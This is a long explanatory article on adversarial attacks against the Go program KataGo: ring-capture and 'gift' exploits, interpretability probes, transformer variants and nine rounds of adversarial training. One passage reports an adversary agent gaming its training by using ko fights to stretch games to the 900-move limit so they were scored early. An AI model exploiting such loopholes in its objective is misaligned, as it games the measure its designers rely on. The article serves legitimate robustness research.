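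In the same interview, Wu was more cautious about the cause, saying that people are "not entirely sure" why networks make this mistake. Wu's example this time was the usual way of spotting a false eye from the points around it, which can fail for a ring. A network may have learned several such shortcuts that are reliable for ordinary groups but wrong for rings. This broader explanation fits more of what people know about KataGo, but it is harder to test because it gives researchers no particular calculation to look for.

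### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues tried to find where in the network the judgement goes wrong. Each main layer of the 2022 network produces 256 channels, each a 19×19 grid of numbers, so a position yields more than 92,000 numbers per layer. To see which of them respond to a ring, the researchers made pairs of positions that were as similar as possible, except that the ring was closed in one and broken or incomplete in the other.

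They made three such pairs: a simple one built by hand, one taken from a game that a team member had played against KataGo, and one based on a game by the adversary. The two positions in a pair differed in the colour of one stone or two neighbouring stones, or in the location of a single stone. They had the same best next moves, the same liberty counts and the same life or death of every group, and their scores differed by at most one point. A good human player would judge both positions alike, but in the first two pairs, where the ring was already doomed, many versions of KataGo judged them very differently.

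In these pairs, the best moves are the same whether or not the ring is closed, so the distance to the capture alone cannot explain why KataGo's judgement changes so much. The writer gwern suggested that explanation in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about robustness in Go programs, saying that the attacks might work by pushing the capture too many moves into the future for the network to detect. Distance does matter to the search, which corrects many of these errors once it reaches the capture.

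When the researchers compared the numbers inside the 2022 network, two or three channels in layer 26 stood out. Breaking the ring changed their values across the whole board, not just near the altered stones. The same channels stood out in all three pairs, though less strongly in the third, where the ring was safe anyway. As a check, the researchers made a fourth pair in which the ring was already broken in both positions, and the difference in those channels was not unusual.

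They also ran nine successive versions of KataGo on one of the ring positions. The last two had trained on examples of the attack. All the versions gave similar numbers up to about layer 11. After that, the most recent version began to differ from the 2022 network, especially from layers 21 and 22 onwards. In layer 26, it differed most in the channels that change when the ring is broken. Training on rings and removing a ring therefore had similar effects on this part of the network.

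The versions already differ clearly about five layers before layer 26, so the channels there may only be passing on an error that arose earlier, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The channels may also not be specific to rings. Breaking a doomed ring changes KataGo's estimate of who is winning, and any channel that carries this estimate would change with it, perhaps across the whole board. The weaker response in the third pair would fit this explanation too, because KataGo has less to misjudge when the ring is really safe.

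A better test would change these numbers instead of only comparing them. Researchers could copy the values of the suspicious channels from the broken-ring position into the closed-ring position, then check whether KataGo's estimate becomes correct. They could repeat this at earlier layers to find where the error begins. No published study seems to have done this for KataGo and rings, including in 2025 and 2026.

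Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's network, wrote in the 2023 discussion that it was probably not hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works, but that a group studying a problem related to liberty counting had made little progress. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) investigates how Leela Zero reads ladders, and a commenter suggested the ring attack as a particularly interesting application. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position using only KataGo's outputs, specifically its forecasts of who will own each point. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) measures how much individual components inside a chess network affect its handling of knight forks, and finds that the important ones lie in deeper layers at higher skill levels. A similar analysis of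 KataGo could separate the components that cause the ring error from those that react to it.

### A Go program without convolutions

As far as anyone could tell, all the programs with the weakness used convolutional networks, so Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional core of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition. The transformer divides the board into small patches, here two points by two, and uses an operation called attention to let any patch draw on information from any other in a single layer. Information no longer has to travel from point to neighbouring point. Wu had said that the result with a transformer could go either way.

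The researchers kept KataGo's inputs and output layers. They first trained a 4-layer transformer by self-play. They then trained an 8-layer one and a 16-layer one, each starting from the games of the smaller ones. None of the games came from convolutional programs. Training took 563 V100 GPU-days in total. The final transformer was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search. Its estimated rating was 3,863 at 32,768 visits, just below the highest human rating on record, and 3,974 at 65,536 visits. It also won two of three games against professionals.

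The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. That rate is low, as it was against ELF and Leela Zero, but far higher than a novice could achieve. The researchers retrained the adversary against the transformer for 409 GPU-days, and the new version won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, still by capturing rings. In one of these games, shown on the project's page *Vision transformer*, the transformer captured the stones inside its ring at move 255, which would normally have saved the ring. The adversary then built a new group in the same space, and by move 283 the ring could no longer be saved.

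Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits, and the study describes this as the easiest of its hand attacks. He gave the groups around the ring plenty of liberties, so the transformer could have escaped only by recognising the danger early.

For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a 10-block convolutional network with the same self-play settings. The adversary retrained against the transformer was also very effective against this network, so the weakness it exploited was not peculiar to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of play, which may mean that transformers are slightly more robust at equal strength.

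The retrained adversary still won on boards as small as 13×13, although smaller boards should have helped if the problem were that 16 layers are too few to analyse a ring covering much of a full-sized board. The researchers also built an 11×11 position that Black is winning, in which the transformer at 512 visits gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they swapped a single stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%. More search corrected this particular error: at 2,048 visits, the transformer gave White a 6.5% chance in the original position.

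Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. The experiment shows that the error can arise without convolutions, but convolutions may still contribute to KataGo's error, because two networks can fail in the same positions for different reasons. The experiment also does not rule out repeated counting. Attention lets a network relate distant points, but the network still has to learn which stones connect, and a transformer might also add up liberties along a chain without keeping track of which stones it has already counted.

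The researchers leave open whether a much deeper transformer or some other design would solve the problem. The transformer shared its inputs and output layers with KataGo, but these are less likely to be responsible, since ELF and Leela Zero, which follow AlphaZero's plainer design, make the same mistake.

### A hybrid that learned from human games

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) had more success with ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks, which they introduced in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. (None of them is KataGo's David Wu.) For full-sized Go, they compared a ten-block convolutional network with a hybrid in which three of the ten blocks were transformer blocks. To save computing time, they trained both on a million games between strong amateurs on the Tygem server instead of self-play games.

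The researchers first checked whether the networks could predict who would own the stones in a ring, using 24 games between the cyclic adversary and KataGo. They scored ownership as 1 for Black and −1 for White, so a confident forecast of the wrong owner gives a squared error of 4, while a forecast of 0, which favours neither player, gives an error of 1. The convolutional network's average error was 2.58, so it often confidently forecast the wrong owner. The hybrid network's average error was 1.07, about the same as always forecasting 0, but it varied from nearly 0 in some games to 3.19 in another.

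Both networks then played against the adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring, 30 times each. The adversary succeeded in 70.4% of the games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the hybrid. Against the hybrid, its success rate ranged from zero in one position to 50% in another. The hybrid was also better at predicting the outcome of ladders, which depend on distant stones in a similar way. It was correct in 80% of cases, compared with 59% for the convolutional network.

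| Network | Trained on | Test | Adversary's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | its own line's self-play | original adversary, full games, 512 visits | 2.5% |
| Transformer | its own line's self-play | retrained adversary, full games, 65,536 visits | 78% |
| Convolutional, 10 blocks | human games | original adversary, ring already on the board | 70.4% |
| Hybrid, 10 blocks | human games | original adversary, ring already on the board | 23.9% |

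The hybrid's 23.9% is not directly comparable with either of the transformer's results. Ju and colleagues made the attack easier by starting their games with a ring in place, but they did not retrain the adversary against the hybrid, and the transformer had also looked fairly safe until its attacker could adapt to it. The fair comparison is between the two ten-block networks, which learned from the same games and faced the same positions. The transformer blocks made a large difference between those two, so a network's design seems to affect how badly it misjudges rings. Removing convolutions is not enough to fix the problem, however, since the pure transformer was still vulnerable.

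### Is self-play to blame?

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. Both copies of the program misjudge rings as safe, so neither tends to attack them, and training may settle on a method of judging groups that works for everything except rings.

The transformer's loss to Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, gives this idea some support. Li won after playing the Flying Dagger, an opening that early versions of KataGo had also handled badly. The developers had added variations of the opening to KataGo's training, but the transformer's training did not include them. In the rematch, Li agreed to avoid the opening, and the transformer won. A network with a different design, trained by much the same kind of self-play, seems to have developed two of KataGo's old blind spots.

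But the networks in Ju and colleagues' study had never trained by self-play, and the convolutional one, which had learned only from people, still misjudged most of the rings. It was much smaller than KataGo's network, so some of its errors may just reflect weak play. Still, it was confidently wrong about who owned a ring, which is very similar to KataGo's mistake. Ju and colleagues even suggest that self-play might make their hybrid more robust.

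Both kinds of training provide few examples of large rings, because strong humans rarely build them and neither do programs playing against themselves. Self-play may therefore be at fault mainly because it produces too few unusual positions, not because learning from one's own games is harmful. Early results from KataGo's training on ring positions fit this view. KataGo still learned by self-play, but its developers began starting a few tenths of a percent of the games from ring positions. Within two months, Wu reported dramatic changes in how it judged many of these positions.

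The network's design and the choice of training games may also worsen each other's effects. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, gwern argued that a network that cannot easily represent rings in general might learn to avoid them in one corner, then forget this when an opponent starts building them in another. More varied opponents might expose such gaps sooner, but they would not necessarily help the network learn a general rule.

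A broader suspicion, which Tseng and colleagues also mention, is that the weakness comes from deep learning in general. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that rings can confuse people too, but that people usually understand them after a few examples. Networks seem to need examples of many combinations of liberties, eyes and surrounding groups, and may still fail on a new one. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) reports a loosely similar problem in a Go agent based on a language model. The test used 1,000 pairs of positions in which a move put stones in atari in one position but not in the other. The agent judged both positions correctly in only 14.6% of pairs and called both atari in 58.1%. It also recognised atari less reliably for larger groups. But the agent learned in a very different way from KataGo, and the test was not about rings, so the result is weak evidence of a common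 cause.

The shortage of examples is the best supported of these explanations because it fits programs with different designs and training. More examples might teach a network to recognize rings in general, or only to handle the rings it has seen. Researchers could test this by adding many more rings to the training games and then letting an attacker search for new rings that the network misjudges.

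## KataGo's own remedy: training on examples of the attack

KataGo's developers have included ring positions in its training since December 2022, and the researchers behind the attack have kept trying to beat the resulting networks. No program can be expected to beat every possible opponent, so Tseng and colleagues proposed three more modest standards for a successful defence.

### Three yardsticks

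Tseng and colleagues consider a program human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result by taking over some of its decisions. They imagine an observer who knows everything about the game and can choose any of the program's decisions to hand to that person. In Go, the simplest standard for "substantially better" is a win instead of a loss.

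The observer chooses the moment because a person without help would have to predict the program's mistakes, while a person who had seen the rest of the game would know too much. The word "consistently" excludes lucky guesses, and "intentionally" excludes a beginner who saves a ring only by capturing every stone in reach. The definition also applies to a particular set of opponents. Otherwise no program could pass, because one could invent an all-powerful opponent that beats any machine but resigns as soon as a human takes over.

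The December 2023 network, which had trained on rings for a year, does not meet this standard. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the research team's website, describes a game in which the network could still have saved its ring at move 210 by connecting it to other stones. With 65,536 visits, the network played elsewhere, and the adversary captured the ring at move 217. The observer would only have to hand over move 210 or an earlier one, because an amateur can almost always save a ring like this.

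A program's training-compute robustness at level p is the smallest amount of compute that can train an opponent to win at least a fraction 1 − p of its games against the program, while using no more compute per move than the program does. At the 50% level, this can't exceed the compute used to train the program, because an equal copy would win half the games. It is zero if the attacker can read the weights, since they can copy the program without any training. Nobody can try every way of training an attacker, so a successful attack shows only that the true figure is no higher than the compute used to train that attacker.

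The strongest attack on KataGo's May 2024 network took 3,671 V100 GPU-days, including the earlier adversaries it was built from, and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. The network itself took an estimated 41,511 GPU-days to train, so winning half the games against it at that visit count takes at most about 9% of the compute used to train it.

Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a program's results improve when it searches more. As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues played each program against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against an adversary than against the copy, the program is poor at correcting the mistakes the adversary exploits.

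Extra search helps KataGo against the ring attack, but far less than it helps in ordinary play. One attack on the December 2023 network won 65% of games when the network used 4,096 visits and 27% when it used 65,536, which is sixteen times as much search, or four doublings. KataGo's site estimates that doubling its speed adds roughly 150 to 250 Elo points. At the lower figure, four doublings would add 600 points, and a copy still using 4,096 visits would win only about 3% of games against the stronger version. The attack's drop from 65% to 27% corresponds to only about 280 points. The site's estimate is rough and may be too high for such deep searches, but the gap is large.

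### Starting games from a ring

From mid-December 2022, KataGo started about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack already under way. David Wu chose positions based on the adversary's strategy and included contrasting examples. These matter because a network trained only on doomed rings could learn to treat safe ones as lost too.

From each of these positions, KataGo played both sides to the end as usual. Its search could find the capture or a move that prevented it, and the final result gave the network a correct example of whether the ring survived. This uses training time efficiently because the games start close to the difficult decision, whereas in a full game against the adversary, KataGo would first spend a hundred moves or more building the ring. However, somebody has to know which positions to include.

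The method was not new. KataGo starts about 14% of its self-play games from various custom positions. Ring games were a tiny share at first, but online players kept finding new configurations that KataGo misjudged. As the developers added these, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

Wu had estimated that large rings that are not already safe occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. If that also holds for self-play, even the first batch of positions, with its 0.08% share, increased the number of such games by at least 80%, and the later additions made them several times as common as before. KataGo still spent almost all its training on ordinary Go. The December 2023 and May 2024 networks both play at a superhuman level with only 64 visits, so the remedy did not noticeably weaken KataGo's normal play.

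### New networks, new adversaries

The original adversary had won 97% of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. Its win rate against newer networks fell sharply only after they had trained for several hundred million more steps. By May 2023, after five months of training on examples of the attack, KataGo had largely learned to deal with it. The adversary won none of 50 test games against that month's network at 32 visits, and 119 of 2,050 (5.8%) when the network played without search.

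Wang and colleagues then retrained the adversary against the new networks for another 1,155 GPU-days. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way.

The defence had increased the compute needed for the attack. When the researchers trained the original adversary from random weights, about 1,200 GPU-days were enough for it to win 94% of games at 4,096 visits. After the defence, a similar amount of training produced only half that win rate, even though the adversary could already build rings when the training began. The researchers thought it plausible that exploiting KataGo could require a prohibitive amount of compute if it trained on many more ring positions.

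KataGo's December 2023 network had received about 3.3 times as much ring training as the May network, measured by training data since the remedy began. It also had a new design that played better for the same computing time. Tseng and colleagues continued training the retrained adversary for 1,098 GPU-days. They called it the continuous adversary because they repeatedly replaced its opponent with KataGo's latest network. It won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

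The continuous adversary almost always built the same shape inside the ring, whereas the original adversary used more varied ones. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had taught it to defend against many versions of the attack, so the adversary had to specialise in one that still worked.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the continuous adversary's games to KataGo's training. The continuous adversary's win rate fell faster than the original adversary's had, and against the May 2024 network it won 3% of games at 4,096 visits. Perhaps KataGo learned this defence sooner because the attack was so uniform, or because it had already learned something about similar rings.

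By May 2024, KataGo had received 4.7 times as much ring training as a year before. Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that Wang and colleagues had retrained in 2023 and trained it for another 293 GPU-days against this newer network. It then won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They called it the big adversary because its rings were larger than before and oblong. They stopped training while its win rate was still rising, because generating games against deeper searches had come to require a lot of compute.

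| KataGo network | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 32 | original | 0% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | retrained in 2023 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | retrained in 2023 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | continuous | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | continuous | 27% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | big | 35% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | continuous | 3% |
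| May 2024 | 4,096 | big | 75% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | big | 56% |

The big adversary won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network, even though it had trained against the May 2024 network instead. The December network was therefore more vulnerable at 65,536 visits than the continuous adversary's 27% had suggested. *Beyond the Board* had interpreted the continuous adversary's results as showing that attacks were harder to carry out against the December network. That is probably true, but some of the difficulty came from the continuous adversary itself.

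For the same reason, the fact that the last attack took little compute does not show that the May 2024 network was easier to beat than its predecessor. Tseng and colleagues think the continuous adversary learned slowly because its curriculum was long and because it happened to settle on a narrow attack that was hard to improve. But the three rounds of retraining took 1,155, 1,098 and 293 GPU-days, so there is no sign that the compute needed rose as KataGo trained on more rings.

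The training helped KataGo somewhat. The original adversary still won 72% of games when the 2022 network used ten million visits, while the big adversary's win rate fell to 56% at 65,536 visits. The new networks were also almost immune to the older attacks. However, an attacker who could retrain could win more than half of games, or close to half, against each of them at 4,096 visits.

### The gift attack

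Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses unrelated to rings. They started from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had specialised in rings, hoping that this would encourage it to explore. After another 1,697 GPU-days of training, it won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones at the wrong moment. Training the adversary took only 6% as much compute as training the network.

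In a simplified example, three points, A, B and C, lie in a row. KataGo has a stone on B, and A and C are empty. The adversary holds all the other points next to A and B, while KataGo holds all the other points next to C.

1. KataGo plays on A for no good reason. Its stones on A and B now have only one liberty, at C.
2. The adversary plays on C and captures both stones.
3. The adversary's new stone has only one liberty, at B. KataGo would normally play there and capture it.
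4. That capture would leave a KataGo stone on B and nothing on A or C, exactly as at the start. Positional superko forbids this repetition, so KataGo has to play elsewhere.
5. The adversary plays on B, which leaves A as an eye.

If the adversary's group has another eye, it is now alive, although KataGo could have left it dead by doing nothing. Some rule sets forbid a repetition only if the same player is also to move. Under those rules KataGo could retake, but that would only restore the original position. KataGo therefore gains nothing from the gift under either rule.

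In one of the sample games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and did so several more times. At move 263, the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, after which offering stones there again would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo did this at move 344. It was apparently still ahead, but it repeated the mistake on the left side at move 366, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

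KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, and it had trained with superko rules. But Wu found that its predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. His best guess was that the network had overgeneralised. The rule almost never affects which move is best, and similar shapes occur in ordinary games where the order of moves makes them harmless.

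This error is only two or three moves deep, so search finds it much more easily than a doomed ring. The gift adversary's win rate fell sharply beyond 1,024 visits. Its wins at 512 visits did not depend entirely on searching more than KataGo. Tseng and colleagues reduced the search used by this adversary and two others that worked mainly at low visits, and the three still won between 13% and 29% of their games with no search at all.

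The gift adversary was also very specialised. It won no games against the 2022 network, even when that network used only 4 visits. Wu found that older networks misjudged the gift positions too, so the weakness was probably older, but the adversary had learned to steer only recent networks into it.

Wu added gift positions to the training in February 2024, along with the new rings. Against the May 2024 network at 512 visits, the gift adversary won none of 200 games. No study seems to have retrained the adversary against that network, so this result shows only that KataGo learned to stop one version of the attack. Other versions may still work, although a mistake only a few moves deep should be easier to remove than the ring error.

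The adversary also learned to exploit the 900-move limit on its training games, using ko fights to prolong play until the software scored the board as it stood. At one point, 59% of games reached the limit. The researchers began counting these games as losses, which reduced the share to 22%, and then eliminated them by making the penalty larger than for an ordinary loss.

### Beating the retrained networks by hand

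Kellin Pelrine tried to copy all three attacks on the December 2023 network after studying the game records, again without computer help during play. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo played without search. It was easy to get KataGo to make the mistake, but he also had to keep the score close enough for the mistake to matter. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never made the mistake.

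Tseng and colleagues suggest that the attacker needs KataGo to rate the gift highly enough to play it, but not to search that part of the board so thoroughly that it finds the refutation. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those instead. The trained adversary can probably balance these requirements more precisely than a person can. A ring attack doesn't require this balance, because the less KataGo searches around the ring, the better for the attacker.

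The continuous adversary's ring attack was the hardest to copy. Pelrine failed more than 20 times before he won a game at 512 visits. Even when he built the ring and the distinctive shape inside it, KataGo kept responding to the danger in time. In the game he won, his move 277 threatened to cut off some stones attached to the ring and also removed one of the ring's liberties. KataGo gave up those stones. It was still far enough ahead to win if it saved the ring, but it missed its last chance to do so at move 280.

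The threat worked well as a distraction because it was a valuable move in its own right. KataGo also made the critical mistake when given 4,096 visits, so Tseng and colleagues think a person could win this way against deeper search, though probably only after many attempts.

The big adversary's approach was much easier. On his third attempt, Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, 64 times the level at which it becomes superhuman. He built a large ring and, as in his game against the transformer, gave the groups around it plenty of liberties. At move 142, KataGo made an odd defensive move that suggested it had detected a threat, and later it nearly broke out. KataGo could still have saved the ring at move 232 but played elsewhere, and Pelrine captured the ring at move 253.

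These games are too few to establish a win rate, and Pelrine chose the December network rather than the May 2024 one so that he could compare the attacks. But they show that a strong amateur could still exploit the weakness after a year of training on rings. The training had probably made the attack harder for a person, though, since Pelrine had earlier won nearly every game against the KataGo bot on KGS.

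### Where KataGo stands now

The network that the big adversary attacked is now well out of date. In May 2024, KataGo's developers introduced a larger network that runs more slowly but plays better in the same total time. Tseng and colleagues did not attack it, because they would first have had to merge a newer version of KataGo into their modified victim-play software.

KataGo has continued to change since then. Its two main releases in 2025 mostly concerned training data, numerical stability and support for very large boards. In March and April 2026, the site added two strong networks trained with help from the contributor hzyhhzy and the company ZhiziGo, and KataGo began using the larger one for self-play. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official version to support transformers, which the developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models.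 Self-play began moving to transformers in late August. By mid-November, the strongest network with a reliable rating was a transformer, although the developers had said in September that training problems were probably still holding the new models back.

The updates on KataGo's site include no announcement of a fix for the ring error. In the undated interview with Go Magic, which does not mention the new transformers, Wu said that adding examples by hand "mostly works okay" and that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he called the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable in positions of this kind.

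Wu explains that ring fights vary in too many ways to cover by hand. The ring may be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled, and the surrounding groups may have few or many liberties. There may also be a ko, or another ring inside the first. Even eight such features with three possibilities each would give 6,561 combinations. Self-play explores a similar variety on its own in ordinary capturing races, but not in ring fights.

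It is unclear how the switch to transformers has affected the weakness. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues beat with ring attacks was weaker than KataGo and had trained without KataGo's custom positions. KataGo's transformers have presumably learned from games that include rings, but no published experiment has tested a transformer trained that way.

No one appears to have published an adversary trained against KataGo's larger networks from 2024 onwards or its transformers. The last direct test of an official network is therefore the attack on the May 2024 version, more than two years ago. Retrained adversaries have beaten every official network they have been tried on, so a new one would probably find some ring that today's KataGo evaluates wrongly, but there is no evidence of how much computing this would take or how often it would win. Playing the old adversaries against the new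 networks would take much less computing. But if the old adversaries lost, that would be only weak evidence that a retrained one would lose too, since the continuous adversary rarely beat the May 2024 network, while the big adversary still won most of its games against it.

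## Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers could only train it on rings that somebody had already found, and retrained adversaries kept finding others. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried iterated adversarial training. They trained a victim to resist the latest adversary, trained the adversary to beat the improved victim, and repeated this nine times, hoping to exhaust the possible attacks.

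### How a round worked

The first victim was KataGo's 2022 network, and the first adversary was the original cyclic one. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. In KataGo's official training, only a few tenths of a percent of games start from ring positions. The researchers put robustness first and accepted some loss of ordinary strength. They also had the victim play full games against the adversary, so nobody had to pick positions by hand.

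The researchers chose to play 18% of the games against the adversary after preliminary experiments. The network often became much weaker at ordinary Go when self-play supplied 80% or less of the training data, and it learned to beat the adversary more slowly when self-play supplied 95% or more, so they settled on 90%. A self-play game yields about twice as much data as a game against the adversary, because the network learns from both players' moves in self-play but only from its own against the adversary. In every 100 games, the 82 self-play games therefore supply about 164 of 182 units of data, or 90%.

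Once the victim's win rate levelled off, the researchers froze the victim and retrained the adversary against it. In the later rounds, the adversary started against a victim that searched very little and faced deeper searches as it improved. The researchers stopped training the adversary when it won most games at a chosen number of visits or had used up its share of the computing budget.

| Round | Victim's training (GPU-days) | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | The new adversary's typical attack |
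|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | small living group inside a ring that has an eye |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | very large group inside the ring |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | smaller ring, nearer the centre, with less regular shapes |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | small inside group at the edge of the adversary's own territory |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | much the same as in round 4 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | much the same as in round 4 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | inside group with kos, usually two or three |
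| 8 | 32 | 308 | inside group with kos, usually one |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | small, diamond-shaped inside group |

Over the nine rounds, the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days to train and the victims 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. A victim usually approached its best result quickly, while an adversary needed many more games, and those games took more compute as the victim searched more deeply. In round 4, the researchers trained the adversary for a long time against an intermediate version of the victim. They later thought they could have skipped this stage and saved 420 GPU-days, which would still have left a ratio of nearly 17 to 1.

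### Old attacks fail, new ones work

Each victim soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training to resist. It also remained robust against earlier adversaries, probably because its pool of training data was large enough to keep the games from all previous rounds.

But the victims rarely reached 100%, even though their opponents played Go badly. In the first round, the victim stopped improving after 14 GPU-days, and another 47 GPU-days did not get it to 100%. The victims also depended on search to defend themselves, and always remained vulnerable with only one visit per move. In the last round, the victim won about 97% of its training games at 300 visits throughout, but more training was still improving the network's play with little search, as its win rate at 8 visits rose from 49% to 74%.

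The ninth adversary then won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It had trained only against victims with up to 512 visits, so the attack worked against much deeper searches than those used in training.

Training this adversary and its predecessors took 7,337 GPU-days, or 26% of the 28,296 that Tseng and colleagues count for the final victim. The victim's total includes training the original adversary and those from the first eight rounds, because the victim trained against them. The adversary's total is about a third of the GPU-days spent training the victim's own network.

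The ninth adversary also beat all the earlier victims, even at 4,096 visits. The defence had seemed to work better in rounds 5, 6 and 8, when the adversaries won few games once their victims had 16 visits or more. Tseng and colleagues therefore doubt that the victims from those three rounds were any harder to beat than the last one. They think it more likely that the adversaries had got stuck refining the first method that worked a little.

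### Attackers from outside the loop

The ninth adversary had an advantage because it descended from adversaries that had trained against every earlier victim. A real attacker would normally have access only to the finished program, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against the final victim alone.

The atari adversary started from the same early version of the original adversary as the gift adversary, but it still learned to capture rings. Its method depends on a shape called a bamboo joint, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two empty points. The joint is normally strong because if the opponent plays on one of these points, the owner can play on the other and stay connected.

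The adversary gets the victim to build a long ring that includes several such joints, and surrounds it while leaving many of its own stones in atari. It then threatens to cut one of the joints. The victim should capture some of the stones in atari, but it protects the joint instead. That fills the ring's last spare liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring on its next move. The original adversary had won in a similar way partway through its training.

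After about 500 GPU-days, the atari adversary won more than 60% of games at 256 visits. It ended up winning 81% at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the victim's compute. Its progress then stalled, and it won only 4% at 4,096 visits.

The other outsider, the stalling adversary, started from the finished original adversary and needed only 211 more GPU-days of training. It won 91% of games when the victim used 512 visits, and did equally well there with only 64 visits of its own, but it won 5% when the victim used 4,096. It passes for its first few moves. When it does this as Black, the victim could also pass and win at once through komi, but a KataGo setting prevented that. With the setting off, the attack no longer works as Black. The researchers expect that an adversary trained with the setting off would have found another ring attack.

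| Opponent of the final victim | Share of the victim's compute | Victim's visits | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth adversary | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Ninth adversary | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Atari adversary | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Atari adversary | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
| Stalling adversary | 9% | 512 | 91% |
| Stalling adversary | 9% | 4,096 | 5% |
| Undefended 2022 network, 4,096 visits | 77% | 4,096 | 66% |

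The outsiders' weak results at 4,096 visits are the best evidence that the defence had some effect. At that setting, the original adversary won 94% of games against the undefended 2022 network after 1,206 GPU-days of training. The atari adversary shared the first 164 GPU-days of that training and received 1,401 in total, but it won almost no games against the defended network.

It is less clear how long that protection would last. The original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before its win rate suddenly rose, and the atari adversary's training curve doesn't show whether it was about to do the same. The ninth adversary shows that winning attacks on the final victim exist even at 65,536 visits, but it is unknown how much compute it would take to find one without using the earlier victims.

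### The cost in ordinary strength

The last row of the table shows normal games between the undefended network and the final victim, with equal search. The undefended network won 66% of them, which implies an Elo gap of about 115 points. Tseng and colleagues separately estimated the gap at 107. According to rough figures on KataGo's site, doubling the program's speed raises its rating by more than that. The final victim's estimated rating at 4,096 visits was 5,017, over 1,100 points above the highest human rating on record.

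The defence therefore seems to have made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go, but the attack games may not explain all of the loss. To keep the experiment simple, the researchers trained the victims under a single rule set and switched off several features of KataGo's usual self-play, such as handicap games. They did not train a comparison network with these simplifications but without attack games, so their results cannot show how much each change contributed to the loss.

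The 66% is also a benchmark for the attacks. The undefended network could beat the final victim more often than not with 77% of the victim's compute and no exploit. The ninth adversary did nearly as well at 4,096 visits, with about a third of that compute and far less search.

### Why holes remained

All nine adversaries won by capturing rings. The rings differed in size, position and, most of all, the group inside, but a person who knew how to beat one attack would almost certainly know how to beat them all. The victims handled the attacks they had trained on but lost to the next variation. Tseng and colleagues infer that the victims had learned to deal with particular kinds of ring but had not learned the general feature, a group that closes on itself. This inference fits the results well, but it rests only on wins and losses. No published study seems to have examined the nine victims'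 networks to see what had changed.

Some results suggest that the learning was somewhat broader. The researchers also tested the victims against the continuous adversary, whose games were not part of this experiment. The victims steadily got better at resisting it over the first four rounds, then stopped improving, so practice against some rings had evidently helped against another kind. The ninth adversary also won 36% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits without training against it, so two programs with different ring training still had weaknesses in common.

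In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, David Wu suggested why the range of attacks was narrow. An adversary that has found one winning method has little incentive to look for others, so it will probably find one or two flaws more or less by chance, concentrate on those and miss the rest. If so, the victim met only a small sample of its own weaknesses in each round of the experiment. The samples were also related, because every adversary started from the one before it.

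Suppose, as in the earlier example, there are 6,561 kinds of ring fight, and each round teaches the victim to handle 200 of them. After nine rounds, it can handle at most 1,800. That leaves at least 4,761, and an attacker needs only one of these that it can reliably bring about. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a defence can succeed in every round and still leave most of the weakness in place.

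The victims may also have had too little training, since their 282 GPU-days were only 1.3% of what the 2022 network had already received. This probably explains some of their remaining losses at low visits, but it explains their losses to new adversaries less well. At higher visits, their results against the current adversary had already levelled off, so more games against it would probably have helped them little against the next one.

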